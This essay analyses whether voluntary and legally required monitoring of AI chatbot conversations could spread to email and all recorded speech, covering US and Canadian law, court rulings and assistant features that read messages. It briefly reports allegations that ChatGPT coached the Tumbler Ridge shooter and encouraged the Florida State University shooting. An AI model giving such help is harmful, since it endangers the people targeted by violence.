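The Stored Communications Act of 1986 contains the main federal rule on voluntary disclosure. It generally forbids providers from disclosing the content of messages they hold. However, a provider may disclose communications relating to an emergency to the government if it believes in good faith that the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure without delay. Other exceptions cover consent, protection of the provider's own rights or property, and content that the provider came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.

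The emergency exception permits disclosure but does not require it. Under this rule, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report Van Rootselaar's account, and Anthropic had no duty to report the messages in Florida.

Courts have not yet settled how the Act, a law about messages between people, applies to conversations with a machine, and Cheon and colleagues use it only as a benchmark. Users would not necessarily gain if the Act did not apply. Its general ban on handing over content would not apply either, nor would the exceptions to that ban, so the company's own policies would become a more important limit.

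Some states have gone further with companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. Under New York's law, in force since November 2025, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol that includes a similar notice to the user. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many of these notices they issued, without identifying anyone.

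New York's law literally imposes a duty to search, because an operator has to examine messages to detect suicidal ones. The duty is very mild, though. The chatbot already has to process whatever the user types in order to answer, and it can reply with a helpline number without storing a flag, calling in a reviewer or telling the authorities. Critics who see the law as a first step towards the police reading everyone's chats need to explain how the information would get from the conversation to the police.

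### Canada's Bill C-34

Canadian legislators have come closest to requiring referrals. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026). After Tumbler Ridge, several politicians wanted companies to have a legal duty to notify the police, but the bill doesn't include one. Under a clause quoted in Geist's *Everything All At Once*, a company must publish "the criteria and processes, if any" that it uses to decide whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another police force of content suggesting a risk of death or serious injury. It must also publish the number of notifications and the circumstances. The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by disclosing that it has no criteria.

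If the bill passes, outsiders will be able to see for the first time whether referrals in Canada are rising. Geist, who had argued for disclosure instead of compulsory reporting, thinks this part of the bill is the right approach.

Canada's Bill C-34 would require a review after five years, which must recommend whether to require companies to notify the police. In the meantime, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The guidelines would not be binding, but a cautious company might well follow them, because the commission would also audit companies and could fine them up to 3% of their global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, for breaking the Act.

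The bill requires chatbots to interrupt users over suicidal or violent intentions and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. According to the government's summary, the Act would not require services to "proactively monitor or remove all harmful content". That does not fully answer Luke Neilson's objection, since software would still have to check every message, but the bill does not require staff to send those messages to anyone.

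The rules could cover nearly all the main chatbots, because they apply to an AI system that is capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, whatever its purpose. Geist thinks any general assistant that remembers earlier sessions would qualify, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, unless a future regulation exempts it.

The bill excludes private messaging. The government says it wanted to preserve privacy and focus on services where content can spread publicly and quickly. This exclusion is direct evidence against the claim that legislators who regulate chatbots will treat all private writing the same way. But the government's explanation doesn't fit chatbots well, because an AI conversation normally doesn't spread to anyone else. Legislators will need a better reason if they want to justify treating a chat with Claude differently from a chat with a friend.

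Bill C-34 is not yet law. The House of Commons debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that, as of December 5, 2026, one day of public testimony remained and amendments would follow in the new year. The government has a majority, so the culture minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument is about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate, rather than about calling the police. Miller has also expressed interest in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the commission, so much of the law's reach will be decided after Parliament votes on it.

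Pressure for stronger measures has continued. In September 2026, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

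These reports broaden the complaint against OpenAI. If a chatbot helped someone plan a killing, the problem was its answers as well as the company's failure to call the police, and a duty to report would not fix the answers. Lawmakers could respond by regulating what chatbots say, but a company that must prevent dangerous answers has another reason to examine what users ask.

### Canada's Bill C-22

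Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would let the police compel a provider to identify a subscriber on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than before. It would also let the government require providers to retain metadata. The version that the House of Commons passed capped retention at six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). The bill went through committee, report stage and third reading in the House in a single day, June 18, 2026. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) records that the committee had at most 30 minutes to go through it clause by clause.

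The Senate took longer, and its national security committee adopted 11 amendments, according to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026). One would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation they impose by regulation or order is necessary and proportionate. The committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to data that providers already collect, and an attempt to reopen the issue failed on a 6–6 tie.

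In the full Senate, Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to stop the government from using the part of the bill on providers' obligations to force them to decrypt messages or weaken encryption. Senator Tony Dean opposed it, saying it would erode police powers and was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. Asked whether the amendment could do the first and still be unnecessary, Dean said it could. Senators defeated it 49 to 13.

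The Senate passed the bill on December 3 by 58 votes to 6 and returned it to the House of Commons, which must decide whether to accept the amendments. In *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026), Geist notes that the government supported eight of the committee's 11 changes but opposed the requirement of necessity and proportionality. Whether the House accepts that requirement matters to critics of monitoring because such a limit could lower the added risk.

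The bill does not single out AI companies, but if Hannaford is right that its definition of an electronic service provider covers practically everyone, the government could apply its obligations to chatbots by regulation or order. The encryption clause would probably matter less to AI companies than to a messaging service like Signal, which has said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can already read their users' conversations. Retained metadata would show when and from where someone used a chatbot.

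### Warrants, court orders and request figures

The police can also ask for conversations. In the United States, they usually need a warrant to get the content of stored private communications, so they must persuade a judge that they have grounds for suspicion. In a referral, the company examines everyone's conversations and decides for itself which ones are suspicious.

In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data based on a user's prompts. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of a child-abuse website, who had described some harmless ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. Forbes also reported that OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and handed over information from 132 accounts. Those numbers are very small for a service of this size, though they are now two years old.

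OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all publish figures on government requests, and the latest that Cheon and colleagues collected cover the second half of 2025. These reports are of limited use for judging how far monitoring has spread. Google, Microsoft and Meta give figures for the whole company, so a reader cannot separate requests about chatbots from those about email or social media. Counts of government requests also leave out cases that a company reported to the authorities on its own initiative.

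Courts can also order a company to keep conversations. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the conversations as possible evidence in their civil suit against OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but in November the judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

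This episode supports the critics in one respect. A private lawsuit about newspaper articles was enough to suspend a promise to delete the chats of hundreds of millions of people, even though no legislature had decided that chats should be kept. But the broad retention measure ended within months, once it had served its purpose in the case.

### Which forms exist where

The position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

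| Form of monitoring | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary monitoring | In use at major companies | In use, by the same companies |
| Reporting duty | None for threats of violence under federal law; child sexual abuse material only | None for threats of violence; Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose their practice |
| Search duty | Narrow duty in New York to detect talk of self-harm; California requires a crisis protocol | Interruption duty proposed in Bill C-34 |
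| Duty to retain data or build in access | Court orders in particular cases | Proposed in Bill C-22 |

The first premise is therefore true of companies' voluntary practices, which are still expanding. OpenAI has loosened its criteria, and both OpenAI and Meta have added to the people they can alert. The law has changed less. Where legislators require software to look for danger, they have so far required it to help the user but have let companies decide whether to call the police.

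A legislature could join the two by adding one clause, and Canada's five-year review would consider doing so. But Canada's government drafted Bill C-34 within months of eight deaths, under public pressure to make companies report, and left the duty out. So far, the bill is a counterexample for critics who expect every tragedy to produce a new surveillance power.

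## Whether AI conversations can be told apart from other recorded speech

Canada's Bill C-34 would regulate chatbots but not private messages, and the government has not given a convincing reason for treating them differently. The critics' second premise is that no such difference will last. They could be right because there is no principled distinction between AI conversations and other recorded speech, or because a sound distinction stops working once AI systems handle people's messages, documents and calls.

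### One sentence in six places

Suppose an office worker comes home after a bad day thinking, "I want to hurt my boss." This may be venting or the beginning of a plan, and nobody could tell which from the sentence alone. The table shows what happens to the sentence in six places under American law and practice.

| Where the sentence goes | Who hears it | Who stores it | Who answers | What duty of confidence applies |
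|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper diary | Nobody | The writer | Nobody | None, because nobody else has the words |
| Cloud document | Nobody, unless the writer shares it | The cloud company | Nobody, unless the writer uses an AI assistant in it | Federal law generally forbids the company to disclose the content, with exceptions |
| Search box | No person; software processes it | The search company | Software, with links or a written answer | Mainly the company's privacy policy; courts disagree about constitutional protection |
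| Email | The recipient | The email companies at both ends | The recipient | Federal law restricts the companies; most recipients may repeat it to anyone |
| Therapist's office | The therapist | The therapist, in notes | The therapist | Professional confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger |
| Chatbot | No person, unless software flags it | The AI company | Software, in conversation | Mainly the company's privacy policy; courts have not settled whether the federal law on stored messages applies |

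Whether a chatbot is "like email" depends on which features are compared. An AI company stores the worker's sentence much as an email company does, so anyone who wants to monitor chats because a company already holds them has the same reason to monitor email and documents. But a chatbot also replies, which makes it closer to a therapist, who can ask what the worker means and, in California, must take reasonable care to protect the boss if the danger is serious. A chatbot can ask the same question, but it has no professional licence, and although the conversation may feel like therapy to the worker, its confidentiality is closer to that of a search engine.

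### What the provider's part in the conversation justifies

An email company only delivers the worker's sentence to someone else, while a chatbot replies to it. The reply might calm the worker down or, if the safeguards fail, make the worker angrier or explain how to get past the boss's alarm. The company that built the chatbot therefore bears some responsibility for what follows.

Plaintiffs are asking courts to turn that responsibility into liability. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing about the plan and that the law did not require it to alert anybody. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects social media companies from liability for what their users post. In The Star's *AI complicates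 old Internet privacy risks*, Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union says it is unclear whether the same policy should apply to chatbots. A company that cannot count on that protection has a strong reason to check what people ask its chatbot and how the chatbot answers.

Unlike a notebook, an AI can also give exceptionally dangerous help, such as help designing a pathogen. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, singles out biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and suggests that a monitoring law could cover only attempts to get specific kinds of dangerous help.

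A rule based on the provider's participation would not cover ordinary email or private notes, because no AI takes part in them, but it would probably cover a search engine that writes its own answers. This distinction is principled, so someone can consistently accept monitoring chatbots while rejecting monitoring email.

But this distinction supports less monitoring than companies do now. A worker who tells a chatbot "I want to hurt my boss" is not asking for help. The company has good reason to make sure its chatbot answers well, and to take the sentence into account if the worker asks for the boss's home address the next day. But if it calls the police over the sentence alone, it does so because the worker may be dangerous, and he would be just as dangerous if he had written the same words in an email. The messages that led to the arrest in Florida, as investigators described them, announced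 an attack without requesting help with it. Anthropic's reason for contacting the authorities would apply equally to a message sent through Gmail.

Defenders of referrals can answer that a company whose system has given dangerous help owes more than a bystander does. If the chatbot told the worker how to disable the alarm, the company contributed to the danger and has a special reason to warn the boss. This is a good argument, but it applies only to conversations in which the system gave such help.

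### The user as someone thinking aloud

People who want stronger protection for chats stress that the user is not addressing anybody. The philosopher Étienne Brown notes in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a conversation with a chatbot has no audience, unless the user counts as one. The worker's sentence cannot frighten the boss or win over an accomplice if neither reads it. EFF compares a chat thread to the handwritten diary in which people once kept the same intimate details private.

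A rule that protected words not addressed to another person would cover diaries, private documents and most searches as well as AI chats, but not email. A worker would then have more privacy when telling Claude about their boss than when emailing a close friend about the same thing, which few critics of monitoring would want. Critics who want to protect email too need another reason, such as the trust between people who write to each other.

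The lack of an audience may even weaken the claim to free speech. Brown argues that freedom of expression gets most of its value from reaching other people, and that speaking alone serves few of the interests behind it. But Brown also cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who holds that people need speech to develop a mental life and a perspective of their own. Typing half-formed thoughts to a chatbot can serve that purpose, and some writers would protect it as part of freedom of thought. This use resembles keeping a diary, except that a chatbot can encourage the writer or suggest a method.

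Chatbots invite users to type complete thoughts and follow-up questions, as The Star points out, so a chat log reveals intentions far more plainly than a list of searches. That makes monitoring more useful but also more intrusive. How much a log reveals is a poor basis for a rule that applies only to chatbots, because a law aimed at the most revealing writing would have to cover diaries first.

### How American constitutional law draws the line

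The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have treated government surveillance as a search if it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Supreme Court limited this protection in *United States v. Miller* (1976), on bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), on the phone numbers a person dials. Under the resulting third-party doctrine, a person has no legitimate expectation of privacy in information "he voluntarily turns over ..." (*Smith*, quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). On a strict reading, this would leave AI conversations unprotected, along with email and everything else in the cloud.

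In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to go that far. It held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of emails stored with a commercial provider, and that the government needs a warrant to make the provider hand them over. The court reasoned that Miller's bank had received his records to use in its business, whereas the email company was only an intermediary between writer and reader. An AI company is harder to call an intermediary, because it receives the prompt in order to answer it and there is no other reader. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the provider's participation, which is the best reason for treating chatbots as special, means chats deserve less protection than email.

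In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a phone's location records from a phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The Court considered how revealing the data was, how comprehensive it was, and whether its collection was "inescapable and automatic". De Mello Barreto applied these factors to chatbots in 2025 and found that the last one helps users least, because people still choose to type each question. According to a summary published by the law firm Perkins Coie, a panel of lawyers thought chatbots had become as essential to modern life as the phones in *Carpenter*.

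On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court gave less weight to whether a person had chosen to share information. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a robbery had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to provide data on phones near a certain place at a certain time. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though the data covered only a limited time. The government argued that Chatrie had voluntarily let Google collect his location. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's answer that people do not share private information "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

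The *Chatrie* opinion does not mention AI, but Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think its reasoning applies to chat logs. Kagan compared location history to "a personal journal", and to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that people keep on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers to rely on *Warshak* as well, because *Chatrie* was about location and a prompt is content. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on prompts.

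Like the critics' premise, Kagan's list groups many kinds of stored records together, but the Court used their similarity to extend a protection.

This protection has a large gap, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not companies that choose to scan conversations. Appeals courts have also upheld the federal duty to report child sexual abuse material, because companies remain free not to look for it. The Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A law requiring companies to search would be harder to defend in court. For monitoring, the most important constitutional distinction is therefore between what a company chooses to do and what the government makes it do, and this distinction applies equally to chats and email.

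### What courts have said about chat logs

Judges have so far ruled on chat logs case by case, with mixed results. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan ruled on conversations that a fraud defendant named Heppner had with Claude to prepare for talks with his lawyers. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the conversations, partly because Heppner had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his prompts or Claude's answers. Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness* traces this finding to Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to share conversations with government authorities without a subpoena.

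A privacy lawyer says in The Star's article that privilege could have covered the same thoughts if Heppner had written them in a memo and shown it only to his lawyer. So the court distinguished AI conversations from private notes and gave them less protection. Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) objects that the court's reasoning would apply to all email, because email companies have privacy policies too, yet courts have not held that people give up privilege by using a free Gmail account. The law firm also thinks a chat is arguably more private than an email, since nobody else receives it unless the user shares it.

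The ruling is weak evidence about police access to chats because it concerned privilege, which has its own conditions, and came four months before *Chatrie*. Anthropic also said it had not supplied the transcripts, since federal agents had seized Heppner's devices. But companies make similar arguments from their own policies. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a user's claims because she had accepted terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties. Users can cite *Chatrie* when the police make this argument, but the case does not decide disputes between users and companies.

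Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York state judge, was more protective in June. She quashed a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, ruling that the records were legal research and preparation for litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The same month, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the records of Kim, a securities-fraud defendant, but allowed him to claim privilege over particular items later.

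In each of these cases, someone wanted the chats of a known person. A reverse demand instead seeks unknown people who wrote particular words. For example, the police might ask OpenAI to identify everyone who had typed that they wanted to hurt their boss. Suarez and Mieczkowski expect such a demand to conflict with the ban on general warrants, which let officials search first and find suspects later. A federal appeals court relied on that ban in 2024 when it rejected geofence warrants. Police have already made reverse demands to identify people who searched the web for particular terms. Colorado's highest court held in 2023 that judges must examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching the web involves free expression.

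When a company scans all its conversations for threats, the search is very similar to a reverse demand, but no judge has approved it. If the company then refers a conversation to the police, they may receive one they could not have obtained by asking for everyone who wrote such a threat.

Police often don't need the AI company to hand over conversations. TechSpot reports that in many cases they find them on a phone, and that most people agree when officers ask to search it. One person who agreed was a Missouri student accused of damaging 17 cars. An officer with unrestricted access to a phone can read its texts, notes and AI chats together, regardless of any legal differences between them.

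### Assistants that read messages and transcribe meetings

A rule about AI conversations also requires a stable definition of the term. Defining it was fairly simple when chatbots worked mainly with what users typed or pasted, but several products OpenAI offers in 2026 take in speech that people meant for each other.

ChatGPT's Mac app can use the Apple Messages plugin to search a user's text messages and draft or send replies, according to the August 20 release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports OpenAI's description of the plugin's limits. The user has to install the plugin and grant it several permissions. ChatGPT then reads messages only when a request requires them, and does not automatically upload or index the message history. The messages it reads stay on the Mac by default. But if the user chooses to store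 the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, OpenAI also keeps the relevant messages, under the same rules as the rest of the chat.

Suppose the office worker texts "I want to hurt my boss" to a friend, who asks ChatGPT to summarize the week's messages and keeps the chat in the cloud. A sentence from one person to another is now part of an AI conversation. If OpenAI's software flagged it, the flag would be on the friend's account. A reviewer would have to work out that the friend did not write it, and might not have the messages that show whether it was a joke.

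Computer History, which OpenAI introduced a week before the plugin, covers more activity but leaves OpenAI with less data. It logs clicks, typing and switches between apps, and turns them into notes that ChatGPT can use later. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that it is off by default, that users choose which apps and websites to include, and that it takes no screenshots or audio. OpenAI processes the events on its servers but says it does not retain them afterwards. The notes stay on the Mac as plain text. An earlier version did use screenshots, and in *Chronicle* OpenAI promised not to store these on its servers after processing "unless required by law". That exception matters in practice, since a court suspended OpenAI's deletion of chats in 2025.

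Meetings and calls come closest to becoming ordinary AI chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record* describes a tool that transcribes up to four hours of speech at a time and labels the speakers. It can join Google Meet calls from a user's calendar, and users can start it manually for Zoom or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI deletes the audio after transcription but keeps the transcript under the same retention settings as other conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI also made ChatGPT available to large customers inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. It can summarize discussions among colleagues there, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

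OpenAI could exempt people's messages and meetings from monitoring for threats. But if a monitoring rule covers everything in an AI conversation, it covers more speech each time an assistant gains access to another kind of record. Users and product designers can extend the rule to email or calls one feature at a time, without a legislature acting. This is the strongest support for the critics' second premise. It also fits Volokh's definition of a slippery slope, because other people make the later decisions.

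The process is still far from monitoring all recorded speech. Users or their employers have to turn on each of these features. By default, OpenAI does not store most of what two of the three Mac tools take in, although it processes the Computer History events on its servers. But the pressure is towards more access. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that within six months a descendant of ChatGPT might watch a user's screen and record meetings and calls. Communicate's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT could watch screens, record calls, understand users’ lives* stresses that this was a prediction, not a product announcement. An assistant that is useful because it knows the whole context would give people a reason to turn these features on and leave them on.

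### People who never chose to use an AI

The person who turns on such a feature also makes a choice for others. In a group chat, one member's plugin gives ChatGPT access to what everybody wrote, and the others get no notice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*. The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that this can work like spyware for people who rely on private communication. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer at the security company Lookout, thought that word "a little too strong", since the user has to grant permission, but agreed the risk is significant. The messages are still encrypted between the two devices, but another program can read them once they arrive.

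A recipient could always betray a confidence by forwarding a text or taking a screenshot, but this usually exposed one exchange that the recipient had decided to share. An assistant can search years of messages to answer a casual question, possibly without either the sender or the recipient thinking of this as disclosure.

OpenAI tells users who record meetings to get the right consents from the other people involved. Its *Using your computer and browser* asks users to pause Computer History during communications unless the people involved have agreed. How often users do so is unknown. The law firm Holland & Hart tells lawyers that local processing of their clients' texts is reassuring but does not settle whether the texts remain confidential. Transcripts from Record go into logs that large customers can retrieve, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record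 mode*, so a remark in a meeting can reach an employer's records if one colleague uses Record to take notes.

American constitutional law protects these people less than it protects users. *Chatrie* protects records that a person reasonably views as their own, and courts have often held that the sender of a letter loses the expectation of privacy in it once it arrives. Much the same is true of the worker's text to a friend, even before the friend's assistant reads it.

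Companies and legislators could deal with much of this by deciding what to monitor based on whom the words were addressed to. A monitoring rule would cover only what the user asks the assistant and what it answers, so a text message would not be covered just because an assistant reads it. If the friend asked ChatGPT how to help the worker attack the boss, the rule would apply to that request and the reply, but not to the worker's original text. The rule would be hardest to apply to text that a user pastes into a chat, because the company often cannot tell whether it is a real message, a passage from a novel or the user's own plan.

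Technology could also make AI conversations harder to monitor. De Mello Barreto notes that AI companies could run their models on users' own devices, or develop encryption that lets a system compute an answer without the company being able to read the question. The company could then no longer monitor the conversation from its servers, and the sentence about the boss would be almost as private as in a paper diary, unless a law required the device itself to scan it.

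## How one kind of monitoring could bring about the next

Suppose that 30% of voters want no monitoring, 40% want companies to monitor only AI conversations, and 30% want them to monitor all recorded speech. The middle group can vote with those who want more monitoring to introduce it for AI conversations, and later vote with those who want none to stop it from being extended to email. Volokh, who uses the same figures for street cameras, thinks moderates in this position have little to fear from a slippery slope. This holds only if opinions stay fixed and voters at each extreme prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme.

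The critics' third premise is that something will upset this balance. Volokh describes several mechanisms that could upset it, and some fit AI conversations much better than others.

### Cameras on street lamps

The simplest mechanism is cost. Volokh, in *Slippery Slope June*, imagines a public choosing among no cameras on street lamps, limited cameras whose tapes the police record over every day, and full surveillance with face recognition and a permanent archive. If cost didn't matter, 20% of people would want no cameras, 20% would want only limited cameras, and 60% would want full surveillance but would accept limited cameras if they couldn't get it. However, 30% of the people in the last two groups vote against cameras because they think cameras cost too much.

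| Proposal | Who votes for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full surveillance, before there are any cameras | 70% of the 60% | 42%, fails |
| Limited cameras | 70% of the 20%, and 70% of the 60% | 56%, passes |
| Full surveillance, once limited cameras are up | All of the 60% | 60%, passes |

Full surveillance passes even though nobody has changed their mind about it, because the public has already paid for the cameras and Volokh assumes that the upgrade costs nothing extra. The 14% who wanted only limited cameras provided the winning margin for them, and end up with a system they oppose.

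The same arithmetic can illustrate how monitoring might spread from AI conversations to email. Suppose 20% of voters want no scanning, 20% want companies to scan only AI conversations for threats, and 60% want them to scan email too. Again, 30% of the last two groups object to the cost of building classifiers, training reviewers and setting up a police office to receive referrals. A bill covering AI conversations and email gets 42% and fails. A bill covering only AI conversations passes with 56%. A few years later, when the system is running, a bill to add email passes with 60%.

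These numbers are invented, and others give different results. If only 5% of the last two groups object to the cost, the bill covering both passes at once with 57%. Email scanning then passes whether or not chat scanning comes first, so starting with chats adds no risk. If instead only 45% of voters want email scanned and 35% want to stop at chats, the chat bill still passes with 56%, but the email bill never gets more than 45%, even if it is free. With Volokh's original 20/20/60 split and a simple majority, the slide happens only if the share objecting to the cost is between about 17% and 37%. If the share is lower, full scanning passes immediately, and if it is higher, even the limited version fails.

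Extending monitoring from AI conversations to email is also harder than adding face recognition to cameras. A town can run new software on the cameras it already has, but an AI company's system does not cover another company's mail servers. The definitions, trained reviewers and police office would still be usable for email, and Google and Microsoft, which run both chatbots and email services, could reuse much of the software.

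Savings do persuade officials. According to *Law Enforcement’s Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras*, many American government agencies encourage police to use face recognition on body camera footage. The Justice Department points out that police forces then don't have to hire and train people to review the footage. Governments that don't depend on voters can even more easily use an existing network for new purposes. China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). When a man who had failed to repay loans visited Beijing, the system recognized him at an intersection and displayed his face and name on a billboard.

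Volokh suggests two ways to keep one kind of monitoring from leading to the next: adopting a constitutional rule against the later step, or deliberately making that step expensive, for instance by buying cameras that cannot work with face recognition software. New York's law on companion chatbots comes close to the second, because a company can comply without building a review team or a channel to the police that somebody could later reuse to monitor email.

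Limiting one feature of a system may do little to restrain the others. Police in Albuquerque began using licence-plate readers in 2013 and at first kept the data for six months. Lobbying by the American Civil Liberties Union and public pressure got this cut to 14 days (Crawford, 2025). But the city has far more readers today, partly because they have become cheaper.

### What it costs to listen to everyone

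In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which reveals where people went and whom they talked to, from spying, which reveals what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, but spying remained expensive because keyword filters were crude and easy to evade, and a person still had to listen to the recordings and interpret them. Language models remove much of that work because they can summarize an hour-long meeting, sort millions of conversations by topic, or search old records to find who told a suspect to do something.

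Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, came to a similar view when ChatGPT was new, after asking it to rate how suspicious various statements were. ChatGPT added caveats but scored every statement. Stanley expects that once AI can read text cheaply, others will start monitoring, and for new purposes. A company that never considered monitoring its employees' online posts might start because it is easy, looking first for posts that could damage its reputation and then for signs that employees are thinking of leaving.

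By a rough estimate, an AI model can now process a transcript of everything a person says in a day for just over one cent. The average person speaks 12,792 words a day, according to Fortune's *We're me-maxxing so much we're saying 30 percent fewer words a day* (2026), which reports on 22 studies with 2,197 participants, mostly in the United States. The data end in 2019, and the figure may be lower now, since *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026) reports a decline of 338 words each year. Models process text in units called tokens, with roughly four tokens for every three English words, so a day's speech comes to about 17,000 tokens. Google Cloud charges $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and will charge $1.50 from January 2027. It lists a price of $4 for the more expensive Gemini 4 Argon, starting on December 1, 2026.

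| Model | Price per million tokens | One person's speech for a day | For a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 2026 price | $0.75 | 1.3 cents | $4.70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 2027 price | $1.50 | 2.6 cents | $9.30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, price from December 2026 | $4.00 | 6.8 cents | $25 |

A short written report on each day would add less than half a cent. At 150 words a minute, the same speech lasts about 85 minutes, so a human listener paid $20 an hour would cost about $28. Listening to everyone in the United States would take about 60 million people working eight hours a day. At the 2027 price, Gemini 3.7 Flash could read a transcript of all that speech for about $3 billion a year.

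The estimate leaves out the cost of recording, transcribing and storing the speech, and of checking what the model flags. Checking could be the most expensive part. If the model flagged one person in 10,000 each day, reviewers would have about 34,000 new cases to check. Stanley thinks a cleverer system might not flag fewer innocent people. A keyword scanner might ignore the words "fertilizer" and "truck", but a language model could link them to past truck bombs made from fertilizer. Human readers make bad mistakes too. In 2012, US officials held a British tourist in jail for 12 hours and then refused him entry over a tweet in which "destroy" was slang for partying.

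Google used to talk about targeting advertisements with the content of people's Gmail, and later stopped. Schneier thinks this was almost certainly because advertisers could learn so little from keywords, and he expects companies to resume when models can extract more. He is guessing at Google's motives, but if he is right, some of Gmail users' privacy depended on the technology being poor.

All this makes the monitoring of all recorded speech more likely, but it is a weaker argument against monitoring AI conversations than it first appears. Models get cheaper whether or not anyone uses them to scan chats, so the risk rises either way. Cheaper models also shrink the group that objects to the cost. In the voting example, once that group falls below about 17%, a majority will either approve email scanning at the first vote or reject it on principle, so starting with chats makes no difference.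 To show that scanning chats adds much risk, critics therefore need to rely mainly on other mechanisms.

### Lower legal barriers

A first step can also remove a legal obstacle. Volokh gives the example of gun registration. The US Constitution forbids the police to search every house for guns, but if people must register their guns and the government later bans them, the register may give the police probable cause to search the homes of registered owners. Registration would then make a nearly unenforceable ban practical without increasing support for it.

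A flagged AI conversation could work like an entry in that register. If a user tells Claude about a plan to attack a sheriff's office, a judge may well find grounds for a warrant to search that user's email, phone and notes. Monitoring one kind of recorded speech then gives the police access to the rest. But they get that access one suspect at a time, with a judge's approval, which is roughly what Hannaford and other critics ask for. This would resemble general monitoring only if companies flagged enormous numbers of people.

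To critics, the greater danger is that constitutional protection depends partly on how much privacy judges think people can reasonably expect. In the Heppner case, the court counted Anthropic's privacy policy against the user, and prosecutors could try the same argument with any email company whose policy permits disclosure. For now, *Warshak* and *Chatrie* are obstacles to that. So is the Ninth Circuit's distinction between a duty to report and a duty to search, which gives email users and chatbot users the same protection against mandatory scanning.

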